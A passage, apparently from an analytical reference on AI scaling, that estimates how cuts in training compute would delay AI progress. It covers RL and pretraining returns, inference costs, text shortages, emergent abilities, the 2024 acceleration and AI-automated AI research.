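Each of Khatri's curves describes one model that practises the same set of problems repeatedly, so their ceilings may be compatible with OpenAI's steady gains over four tenfold steps. Developers can also raise the ceiling. In one early recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer answers also raised it, and a larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL compute. OpenAI's long straight line may combine several S-curves, each with harder tasks or better methods than the last. If so, its slope reflects both RL compute and research, and a developer that bought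 only the compute would see smaller gains.

### How pretraining changes the returns to RL

RL works better on a model with more pretraining, although the three-term formula treats the two as separate. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this with chess, where even small models can play reasonably and a program can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then trained them on puzzles with RL. They tried 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

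Each tenfold increase in RL compute added a fixed amount to the puzzle score, as the logarithmic formula predicts, until the curves began to level off. That amount was larger for models pretrained on more games, growing roughly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. A cut in pretraining would therefore give RL a weaker model to start from and also reduce the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

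The best share of compute for RL also rose with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. This is probably partly because the model size was fixed, which limits the benefit of further pretraining. Shen and colleagues found a similar link between pretraining and RL in a language model with 1 billion parameters trained on mathematical text. These models are tiny by current standards, so we can infer little about a frontier developer's budget from the exact shares.

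### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-5 was stronger than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding, but Epoch AI thinks it very likely took less compute to train. In Epoch's illustration, GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training. With the new reasoning methods, the same $2 million of later training could give similar performance after only $20 million of pretraining, which would cut the total from $202 million to $22 million.

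OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI suggests that it lacked the time, experimental compute and training data to do so while competitors, especially Anthropic, were ahead in coding. GPT-5's smaller final run didn't make the project cheaper. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

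Pretraining still gave the expected return in GPT-4.5, although the model is sometimes cited as evidence that pretraining had stopped working. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow drew a trend through eight Llama 3 models and extended it. GPT-4.5, which used ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, did at least as well as the trend predicted. But other ways to improve a model had become much cheaper.

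(That tenfold ratio also matters for the regression by Mertens and colleagues described earlier. It would put GPT-4.5 at about 2×10^26 FLOP, a twentieth of the figure they used. Compute would then explain about 1.9 of the 2.5 in log-odds between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, instead of more than all of it.)

If GPT-5 had followed the old pattern of roughly 100-fold jumps between generations, it would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. For two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, even though compute for the largest runs was growing fivefold a year. The delay formula would have been misleading in that period, because a limit on the largest runs could have stopped models such as Llama 4 Behemoth, which used more compute than the best models without clearly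 beating them, while hardly delaying the frontier.

### Steep returns that flatten

RL seemed to deliver large gains for little extra compute because it started from almost none. Multiplying a small part of total compute by ten hardly changes the total. Suppose pretraining compute stays at 1 unit and each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 16 points on the AIME, about the rate for o1 and o3.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total | Points gained | Points per tenfold step in the total |
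|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – | – | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% | 16 | 430 |
| 1 | 2 | 82% | 16 | 62 |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold | 16 | 22 |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2-fold | 16 | 17 |

The table ignores the AIME's 100% limit. No developer could gain 430 points, but that is the slope someone would calculate from total training compute in the first step. The return to RL is the same in every row, and only its share of the budget changes. Once RL makes up most of the total, the slope for total compute approaches RL's 16 points.

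Under the three-term formula, the best split of training compute is where a little more would add the same capability in pretraining as in RL, so b_P/P = b_R/R. A developer whose slope is twice as large for pretraining as for RL would put two-thirds of its training compute into pretraining. While RL is far below its best share, moving compute into it gives a large one-time gain. After that, compute for pretraining and RL has to grow together.

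By the same arithmetic, a developer can soften a cut in pretraining by doing more RL. On Ord's ratios, doubling pretraining compute improves capability three times as much as doubling RL compute, so RL must grow eightfold to make up for halving pretraining. Take the original pretraining compute as 1 unit. If RL started at 1% of that, the developer needs 0.5 + 0.08 = 0.58 units of training compute instead of 1.01, and the cut causes no delay. If RL already equalled pretraining, the developer would need 0.5 + 8 = 8.5 units instead of 2. A cut that caused almost no delay in 2024 could therefore cause most of the calculated delay a few years later.

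Developers may already be past the point where they could scale up RL while adding little to total training compute. In July 2025 xAI published a chart in which Grok 4's RL appeared to use as much compute as its pretraining. Ord thought the other leading companies were close to that point by late 2025. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up RL tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% of pretraining compute to parity in eight months. Epoch AI expected total training compute to start growing again, and GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders can't check the prediction about GPT-6.

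### What inference buys

A developer can also improve results without further training, by running the model many times and keeping the best answer. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real programming problems, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, an average gain of about 17 percentage points per tenfold increase in attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

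Coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, often rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. This could happen if a benchmark has similar numbers of problems at each tenfold step in difficulty. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt needs about 69 attempts for an even chance of solving it, and a model with a 0.1% chance needs about 690. Each tenfold increase in attempts would then solve a similar number of new problems. But the extra attempts are useful only if someone can tell which one is right. A program can often check code or a formal proof, but there is no similarly simple way to pick the best of 250 business plans.

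Ord compares repeated sampling with o1 in his Forethought essay on log-x charts. Both produce nearly straight lines between scores of about 20% and 80%, so we can't tell from the shape alone whether o1's reasoning is better than brute force. He guesses that it is better, partly because it took so long to develop. In the chess experiments, RL greatly improved the larger models' success on the first attempt but hardly changed the share of puzzles they solved within 16 attempts. Repeated attempts could therefore have produced much of the same gain, given a way to recognise the right move.

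The results for o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that most people find easy, are even harder to interpret. The best score rose from 32% for o1 to 88% for o3. But o3's high-compute setting used over 1,000 times the inference compute of o1's low setting. It cost about $3,000 per puzzle, compared with $3 for an untrained person. OpenAI didn't test the two models at the same inference cost, and it had fine-tuned o3 for this benchmark. These results therefore don't show how much of the gain came from a better model and how much from more spending on inference.

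As with training, Ord is more impressed when a curve gets steeper than when it moves left. He would also count it as real progress if the curve levelled off at a higher score. He points to a METR chart of machine-learning research tasks on which human experts improve faster than AI models as both get more time. On the later charts, o3's curve is to the left of o1's by a factor of about three, which is the less impressive kind of change. He suggests that developers publish results at overlapping levels of inference compute, alongside results for repeated sampling and for people.

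### Falling prices and rising bills

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured what models cost to run between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token. Counting tokens matters because a reasoning model with a lower price per token can use enough tokens to cost more per answer. They then estimated how quickly the cost of reaching a given score fell among the models that offered the best value.

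| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price for the same score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (practice version) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

The last interval includes values below 1, so the data don't rule out a price increase for programming tasks. To isolate the effect of better methods, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, whose prices should stay close to cost because any company can run them. After accounting for cheaper hardware, they found that better methods cut the price of reaching a given GPQA Diamond score by a factor of about 3 each year.

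The price of running the best model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year over the same period. Both trends are possible because the best model keeps changing. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next record needs 100 times as much of it, setting that record costs ten times as much.

Higher spending also accounts for some of the measured progress. Among the best-value models, log-odds on GPQA Diamond rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 a year when the regression held price fixed. The effect was much smaller on the AIME and SWE-bench Verified. It disappeared on GPQA Diamond when Gundlach and colleagues used only the seven record-setting models, although seven are too few to separate the effect of price from that of time.

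The regressions also provide a check on the return to inference. A tenfold higher price is associated with an increase in log-odds of about 1.5 on the AIME, close to o1's 1.39, but only 0.57 on GPQA Diamond. At those rates, spending 100 times as much would raise a model's score from 20% to about 83% on the AIME, but only to about 44% on GPQA Diamond. Some of the higher price pays for larger models, so these aren't pure returns to longer reasoning. Contest mathematics seems to benefit unusually strongly from more inference, so generalising from o1's chart will probably overstate the gains elsewhere.

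### Do inference costs persist?

Ord argues that the move to RL leaves AI companies with a continuing cost. RL helps largely by letting a model make good use of longer reasoning, so customers get the full benefit only if someone pays for that reasoning every time they use the model. In one of his examples, a reasoning model used about 30 times as many tokens as the model it came from. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but each use adds its own inference cost.

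Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes that the burden is persistent. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens with o4-mini in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token was more expensive, but the total cost still fell roughly threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that such costs generally fall very roughly 5–10-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs 30 times too much becomes affordable in 18 to 25 months. The decline could slow, because very small models may never be capable agents, and models trained to imitate larger ones can do better on benchmarks than in real use.

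Epoch AI is also sceptical of Ord's factor of 10,000 for RL. The charts contain few points, and OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a small expense. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of an older standard method. Doubling the slope would reduce the factor from 10,000 to 100, though nobody has shown that the same improvement holds at OpenAI's scale.

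Inference spending may also rise because models are doing larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from using more compute on the same task. Longer tasks also cost more when people do them. Redwood Research estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what people would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as the tasks have become longer.

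Epoch AI has better evidence than Ord on the price of an existing capability. But Ord is right that using the newest capability means paying for a lot of inference, and a chip shortage could raise that price further. To calculate a delay, we therefore have to specify what the milestone costs. A spending cut might barely change when a model first completes a month-long software project at any price, but add a year to the time before an ordinary company can afford it.

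### Buying back a training cut

A developer that loses training compute can make up for part of the loss by using more inference on each task. If the cut removes a fraction q of training compute, inference per task has to rise by a factor of

(1/(1 − q))^r

where r is the number of tenfold steps in inference that replace one tenfold step in training. In the three-term formula, r is the training slope divided by the inference slope.

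Estimates of r differ even when they come from the same research. Ord cites a 2023 study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson for the claim that 1,000 times as much inference compute replaces 100 times as much training compute, which makes r 1.5. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites the same study for the claim that each tenfold cut in inference compute requires one to two tenfold increases in training compute, which puts r between 0.5 and 1.

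A hypothetical developer planned a $1 billion training run and expected to spend $3 billion on inference over the model's life. Halving the run saves $500 million. The table shows what restoring the planned performance with inference would cost.

| r | Inference per task | Extra cost if every task needs it | Share of use at which the saving is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | $1.2 billion | 40% |
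| 1 | 2 times | $3 billion | 17% |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | $5.5 billion | 9% |

If every task needs the full performance, the exchange costs far more than the cut saved. But many customers would be satisfied with the weaker model. If only the hardest tasks need more inference, and they account for 5% of the inference budget, the extra cost is between $62 million and $274 million, which is less than the cut saved. The exchange is most attractive for a model with few but valuable uses, such as one that helps with the developer's own research, and least attractive for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

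The higher inference cost is also temporary. If the price of a given level of performance falls 5–10-fold a year, the decline offsets an extra factor of 1.4 to 2.8 in two to eight months, which is similar to the three to five months of delay calculated earlier for a 50% cut. But some of the price decline comes from better-trained models, so a cut in training could slow it.

Extra inference can't make up for every cut. A model can't do some tasks, however long it reasons, without more RL or pretraining first. The developer also needs spare chips to run the extra inference. If it cut training because investors withdrew, it may be able to charge the customers who want more inference, but if it lost half its chips, giving some customers longer answers leaves fewer chips for everyone else.

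## Other ways the approximation fails, and how to notice

The logarithmic formula can give the wrong delay even for a developer that never changes how it divides its compute. Good training text may run short, or a small loss of compute may leave a model just below the level where some ability appears. The pace of progress may have changed since the slope was fitted, and AI systems that do AI research may make that pace depend on how capable they are. The true delay can be longer or shorter than the calculated one, depending on the failure.

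### When good text runs out

If a developer keeps model size and data in balance, each tenfold increase in pretraining compute requires about three times as much text. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the public stock of usable human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to run out of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

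At 20 tokens per parameter, one pass through that stock of 300 trillion tokens would train a model with 15 trillion parameters and take 2.7×10^28 FLOP. That is 54 times the compute of the $500 million run priced earlier, a level that fivefold annual growth would reach in two and a half years, or in roughly one to four years across the interval. Developers often train smaller models on more text because small models are cheaper to run, and at 200 tokens per parameter the stock would last only about a year. But reinforcement learning uses practice tasks instead of this text, so total training compute can keep growing for longer.

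Once the text runs out, extra compute can still be used to train a bigger model. The table applies the corrected Chinchilla formula to a developer that starts with model size and data in balance.

| Tenfold step in compute | Reducible loss removed if text grows too | Reducible loss removed if text stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 34% | 28% |
| 2nd | 22% | 13% |
| 3rd | 15% | 6% |

If the amount of training text is fixed, the developer needs 22 times the compute to match the gain from one ordinary tenfold step. No amount of compute can match the gain from two. Two ordinary steps would cut the reducible loss to 44% of its starting value, but the shortage of text alone keeps it above 49%.

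Developers can also train on the same text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) reports about 400 training runs, in which up to four passes through a text were almost as good as fresh text and later passes added less and less. By its formula, four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text, 16 passes 10.6 times, and no number of passes more than 16.4 times. Four passes therefore allow slightly more than one tenfold step in compute, which postpones the shortage by over a year and a half if compute grows fivefold a year.

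The evidence on synthetic data is more mixed. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models gradually lose the rarer patterns in human text when each generation trains on the output of the last. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that this loss largely stops if developers add synthetic data to the original text instead of replacing it. Synthetic data also works better where a program can check it, as with mathematics and code, so a shortage of human text would probably affect those abilities much less than others.

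*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites two views of how data relates to better methods. Anson Ho and others have argued that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from each token. If so, better methods ease the data shortage. Beren Millidge claims that most algorithmic progress is itself progress in data. Better filtering of pretraining text looks like a one-time gain, but developers may be able to keep producing data for later training, perhaps with help from AI systems. Outsiders have almost no estimates of what developers spend on data, so they can't tell how much recent progress is due to data.

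The effect on a delay depends on where new data comes from. If the supply of text is fixed, a one-time halving of compute still takes 5.2 months to make up at fivefold annual growth, because larger models still perform better. But the halving reduces capability by less. It normally raises the reducible loss by 13%, compared with only 5% when compute is 100 times the level at which text runs out. If developers obtain new data at a rate that doesn't depend on their compute, some progress continues despite a compute cut, and the formula overstates the delay.

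The error goes the other way when growth slows and we define the milestone as a fixed level of capability. The old slope then makes the milestone look too close, so the calculated delay is too short.

A data limit would show up in a family of models of different sizes trained on the same text. The gain per tenfold step should fall sharply at the largest sizes, and extra passes over the text should stop helping. By the corrected formula, limited size hurt even the 405-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1 model more than limited text did. The family's low slope therefore does not seem to be an early case of a data limit, even though Meta used nearly the same amount of text for all three sizes.

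### Abilities that appear suddenly

The formula describes gradual improvement, but some abilities seem to appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on two- and three-digit arithmetic until training compute reached about 2×10^22 FLOP, then improved sharply.

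Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has five tokens and earns credit only if all five are right. If the model's chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, which are roughly equal steps in log-odds, its score rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the jump became a gradual rise. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit. Small tests exaggerate the jumps further, because a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will usually score zero on 100 questions.

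This is a good reply to the claim that such abilities are unpredictable, but the thresholds still matter. Someone who needs a sum can't use an answer with only four of its five digits correct, so a model's usefulness can change quickly even when the underlying improvement is gradual.

Scoring on multiple-choice tests can weaken the relation between compute and measured performance. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. It started with the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write, and examined each step that turns this probability into a score. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of this probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about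 90% of questions. Rescaling the probabilities to count only the listed options reduced that share to 40%, and converting the result to right or wrong weakened the relation further.

To predict a model's score on a multiple-choice test, researchers would have to predict the probabilities it gives to the wrong options as well as the correct one. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 40% will pick it if the other 60% is spread evenly over three wrong options, but not if it all falls on one of them. More compute usually raises the probability of the correct option, but it also tends to raise the probabilities of the wrong ones, by amounts that vary enormously between questions. Other researchers have found that averaging over many tests reduces the problem, which is another reason to calculate delays with a composite index.

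A small shortfall in compute can therefore matter a great deal for a particular product. An AI agent that must complete 100 steps without an error, and gets each one right 99% of the time, finishes 37% of its jobs. With half the training compute, its success rate per step falls only to 98.7%, at the slope of 0.79 in log-odds that Mertens and colleagues estimated, but it finishes just 28% of its jobs. With a tenth of the compute, it finishes 11%. Only the original agent would be good enough for a customer who needs one job in three to succeed.

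Thresholds don't change the average delay, but they make it uneven, because developers release models at intervals. Suppose a developer releases a major model every six months and a cut puts it three months behind. About half of the planned abilities will still arrive in the intended release and the other half will arrive six months late, so the delay averages three months even though no single ability is delayed by that amount.

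Developers can check whether a threshold lies ahead by tracking the pass rate alongside a measure that gives partial credit, such as the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. If the pass rate stays near zero while the finer measure rises steadily, that suggests a jump in the pass rate is coming. If both are flat, more compute may not help.

### The change of pace in 2024

A formula that fits past progress can fail if progress speeds up. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the ECI rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It also finds that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% from October 2024, enough to shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months.

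Faster growth in training compute can't explain the increase from 8 to 15 points a year. With a slope of 12 points per tenfold step and methods that improve threefold a year, compute growth would have had to rise from 1.5x to 5.9x a year. But compute for the largest language models was already growing about fivefold a year before the break, and for much of the time after it the best models used less than three times the compute of GPT-4.

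A slope of 12 also fits the earlier period poorly. At that slope, fivefold annual growth in compute would by itself have produced 8.4 points a year, leaving no gain to attribute to better methods. A slope of 8 gives more believable numbers, with methods improving twofold a year before the break and 15-fold a year after it. Some of that 15-fold gain probably comes from inference compute, which this calculation leaves out.

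The timing suggests that the acceleration came from reasoning models and the reinforcement learning behind them. Non-reasoning models have improved by only 6 points a year since September 2024, close to the old pace. Epoch AI compared several kinds of trend on four capability measures by testing how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. On those three, two separate straight lines predicted better than the alternatives, which included a curve that keeps getting steeper. This suggests a one-time change of pace.

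The size and date of the break are less certain than its existence. Epoch AI warns that ECI values from before 2023 are very uncertain, and Ho and colleagues note that looking for a single breakpoint is a simplification, since a real acceleration might be gradual. A forum post, *General capability*, makes a more basic objection, that modelling assumptions determine the size of an ECI point and that AI models influence which benchmarks people build. Delays in months don't depend on the scale, but a trend that is steady on one scale can be accelerating on another.

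A calculation based on data from before the break will usually overstate a delay. With the slope of 8, effective compute grew 10-fold a year before April 2024 and 75-fold a year after. If methods stay on schedule, halving compute delays progress by 3.6 months at the old rate and 1.9 months at the new one. (If methods arrive equally late, the delay is 5.2 months at both rates.) For a slowdown in growth, the error comes from the estimated date of the milestone. A level 30 points above today's best model is almost four years away at the old pace and two years away at the new one, so a slowdown that doubles the wait adds almost four years in the first case and two in the second.

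A break in the trend shows up as a run of errors in the same direction. If several new models in a row from different developers land above the line, the line is out of date, though one such model means little. Plotting reasoning and non-reasoning models separately would have revealed this break sooner than fitting a single line to both.

### AI systems that do AI research

So far, progress has depended on compute and on methods that people discover. If AI systems do part of the research, a more capable model helps produce the next one, and a cut in compute slows progress in more than one way. Whitfill and colleagues left this feedback out of their forecast.

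Two papers by the economist Li Gan, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), include it. Both use the equation

dF/dt = φ(F)·(x·K)^(1/2)

F is the AI's capability. At F = 0, AI can do all of the software engineering in AI research, and at F = 1, it beats top human experts at almost everything. K is the lab's compute, x is the share that goes to capability research, and φ(F) is how productive that research is with a model of capability F. In Gan's scenario, φ rises tenfold between F = 0 and F = 1, and a lab at full speed goes from F = 0 to F = 1 in 18 months.

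If nothing else changes, halving research compute multiplies the speed of progress by the square root of one half, or 0.71, at every level of capability. Each milestone then takes 1.41 times as long. But Gan's lab doubles its compute every six months, so its research capacity, (x·K)^(1/2), doubles every twelve. For a milestone planned T months away, the new waiting time T′ satisfies

2^(T′/12) − 1 = √2·(2^(T/12) − 1)

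The function φ has dropped out because both labs pass through the same levels of capability and have the same help at each.

| Milestone planned for | Delay if compute is fixed | Delay if compute doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months from now | 2.5 months | 2.0 months |
| 12 months | 5.0 months | 3.3 months |
| 18 months | 7.5 months | 4.1 months |
| 36 months | 14.9 months | 5.4 months |

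With growing compute, an 18-month milestone takes 22.1 months, an increase of 23% instead of 41%. The delay never exceeds six months, the figure the formula for a one-time cut gives at this growth rate. The loss of capability in the meantime can be much larger than the logarithmic formula implies. In month 18, when the original plan would have reached 1, the lab with half the research compute is at 0.44, because most of the progress in Gan's scenario happens in the last few months.

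These numbers illustrate a mechanism and aren't a forecast. Gan lists the exponent of one half as an assumption. Both papers use the same model, so neither is evidence for the other. With an exponent of 1, the delay to the 18-month milestone would be 5.4 months, and with 0.25 it would be 2.6 months. *Agreements Have a Clock* adds a competitor that starts six months behind and at first gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stops completely, the competitor needs 12 months to reach the leader's level, because there is less to copy as the gap closes.

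### Would compute limit the feedback?

How much a cut matters in the long run depends on whether automated AI researchers could keep speeding up progress without more chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this is plausible. It estimates that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, and that software has improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. If so, progress could keep accelerating as the automated researchers get better, even though each further improvement is harder to find. Forethought accepts that fixed compute limits the number of experiments and that training a new model can take months. But better methods also reduce the compute that each experiment or training run needs, so researchers could do more of them on the same chips.

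One objection to this is that Forethought measures research effort only by the number of human researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also counts experimental compute, which has grown about threefold a year, and concludes that research effort has grown about as fast as algorithmic progress. By that measure, some of the apparently high return to researchers' ideas was a return to experimental compute. A lab with fixed compute might also discover methods that help only in larger training runs.

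AI systems may also be much better at some parts of research than others. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples, with the easy improvements as the low-hanging fruit. If software already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, even a perfect agent can only double its speed. Progress could then come in spurts that end when only problems the agents can't solve are left. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises a related argument by Phil Trammell, that the difficulty of dividing up work and recombining the results may hold back even millions of automated researchers.

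There is some historical evidence for each side. Experimental compute has grown far more than the number of researchers, yet AI companies still pay very high salaries for good researchers, and those researchers still ask for more compute. Neither compute nor researchers looks like a hard limit today. But an experiment often has to be reasonably close in size to the next model to be informative. If training runs grow as fast as experimental compute, the number of informative experiments hardly rises.

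### Is the feedback self-sustaining yet?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers a test. It calls an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep getting faster with no growth in staff or compute. The condition is

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of ln(compute) > 1

The paper puts the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic progress divided by the growth rate of research effort, at about 1. It puts the last term at 6.5, so each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%.

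The paper compares this with Anthropic, whose models gained 16 ECI points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Even if the company's engineers became four times as productive over that period, which the paper describes as an overestimate, their productivity grew only about 9% per point. The feedback therefore seemed too weak to sustain itself in September 2026, though it was getting stronger.

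The result is sensitive to its inputs. A slope of 6.5 per unit of natural logarithm is 15 points per tenfold step. Using the 12 points found elsewhere in this reference instead would raise the threshold to 19%. A return to research of 2 instead of 1, which is closer to Forethought's view, would lower it to under 8%, so the 9% would be enough.

Anthropic was also cautious at first, writing in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. By September, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the system card for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

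Newer, stronger evidence came on 5 November, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on an 11-week investigation with access to internal data. As The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration. In a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR called it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

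This still doesn't show that the feedback sustains itself. METR ruled out an acceleration in the growth of training compute, but compute kept growing, and the test is what would happen if that growth stopped. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

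Anthropic staff who use its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain they reported with an earlier model a few months before. If we took those reports literally and the newer model were less than about five ECI points better, the 15% condition would hold. But people tend to overestimate such gains, and writing code twice as fast doesn't double the rate of discovery if experiments take just as long.

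The feedback widens the range of possible delays. If progress runs 1.9 times as fast with the same growth in training compute, the 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute becomes about 170-fold. Halving compute then causes a delay of only 1.6 months if methods stay on schedule. But that assumption becomes harder to defend, because the AI systems doing the research also need chips. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running its internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If a cut takes away those chips as well, methods arrive late and the delay moves back towards 5.2 months, or beyond that if the AI systems doing research lose a disproportionate share of their chips.

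The clearest sign of feedback is progress that speeds up while compute and staff grow no faster than before. The speedup may appear late in public models. Mowshowitz points out that a single jump followed by the old rate of progress could explain the scores of Anthropic's released models, but doesn't fit its unreleased ones. It would also help if companies reported how much research they get done with each new model and how much compute those models use to do it.

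### Checking a published delay estimate

These questions catch most of the errors that could change an estimate substantially:

- What exactly falls (spending, total compute or the largest training run), and does the growth rate in the calculation describe the same thing?
- Does compute drop once, or does it grow more slowly from then on?
- Do better methods arrive on time or late? A careful estimate gives the answer for both.
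- Does the growth rate come mostly from data after April 2024, and does it include unreleased models?
- Does the milestone lie well beyond the range of the data, where a shortage of text could push it back?
- Is the milestone an average score or one particular ability?
- Does the delay apply to one company or to the whole frontier, and at what price per task?
- How wide is the range? For a one-time halving of training compute, reasonable assumptions give anything from under two months to more than five.
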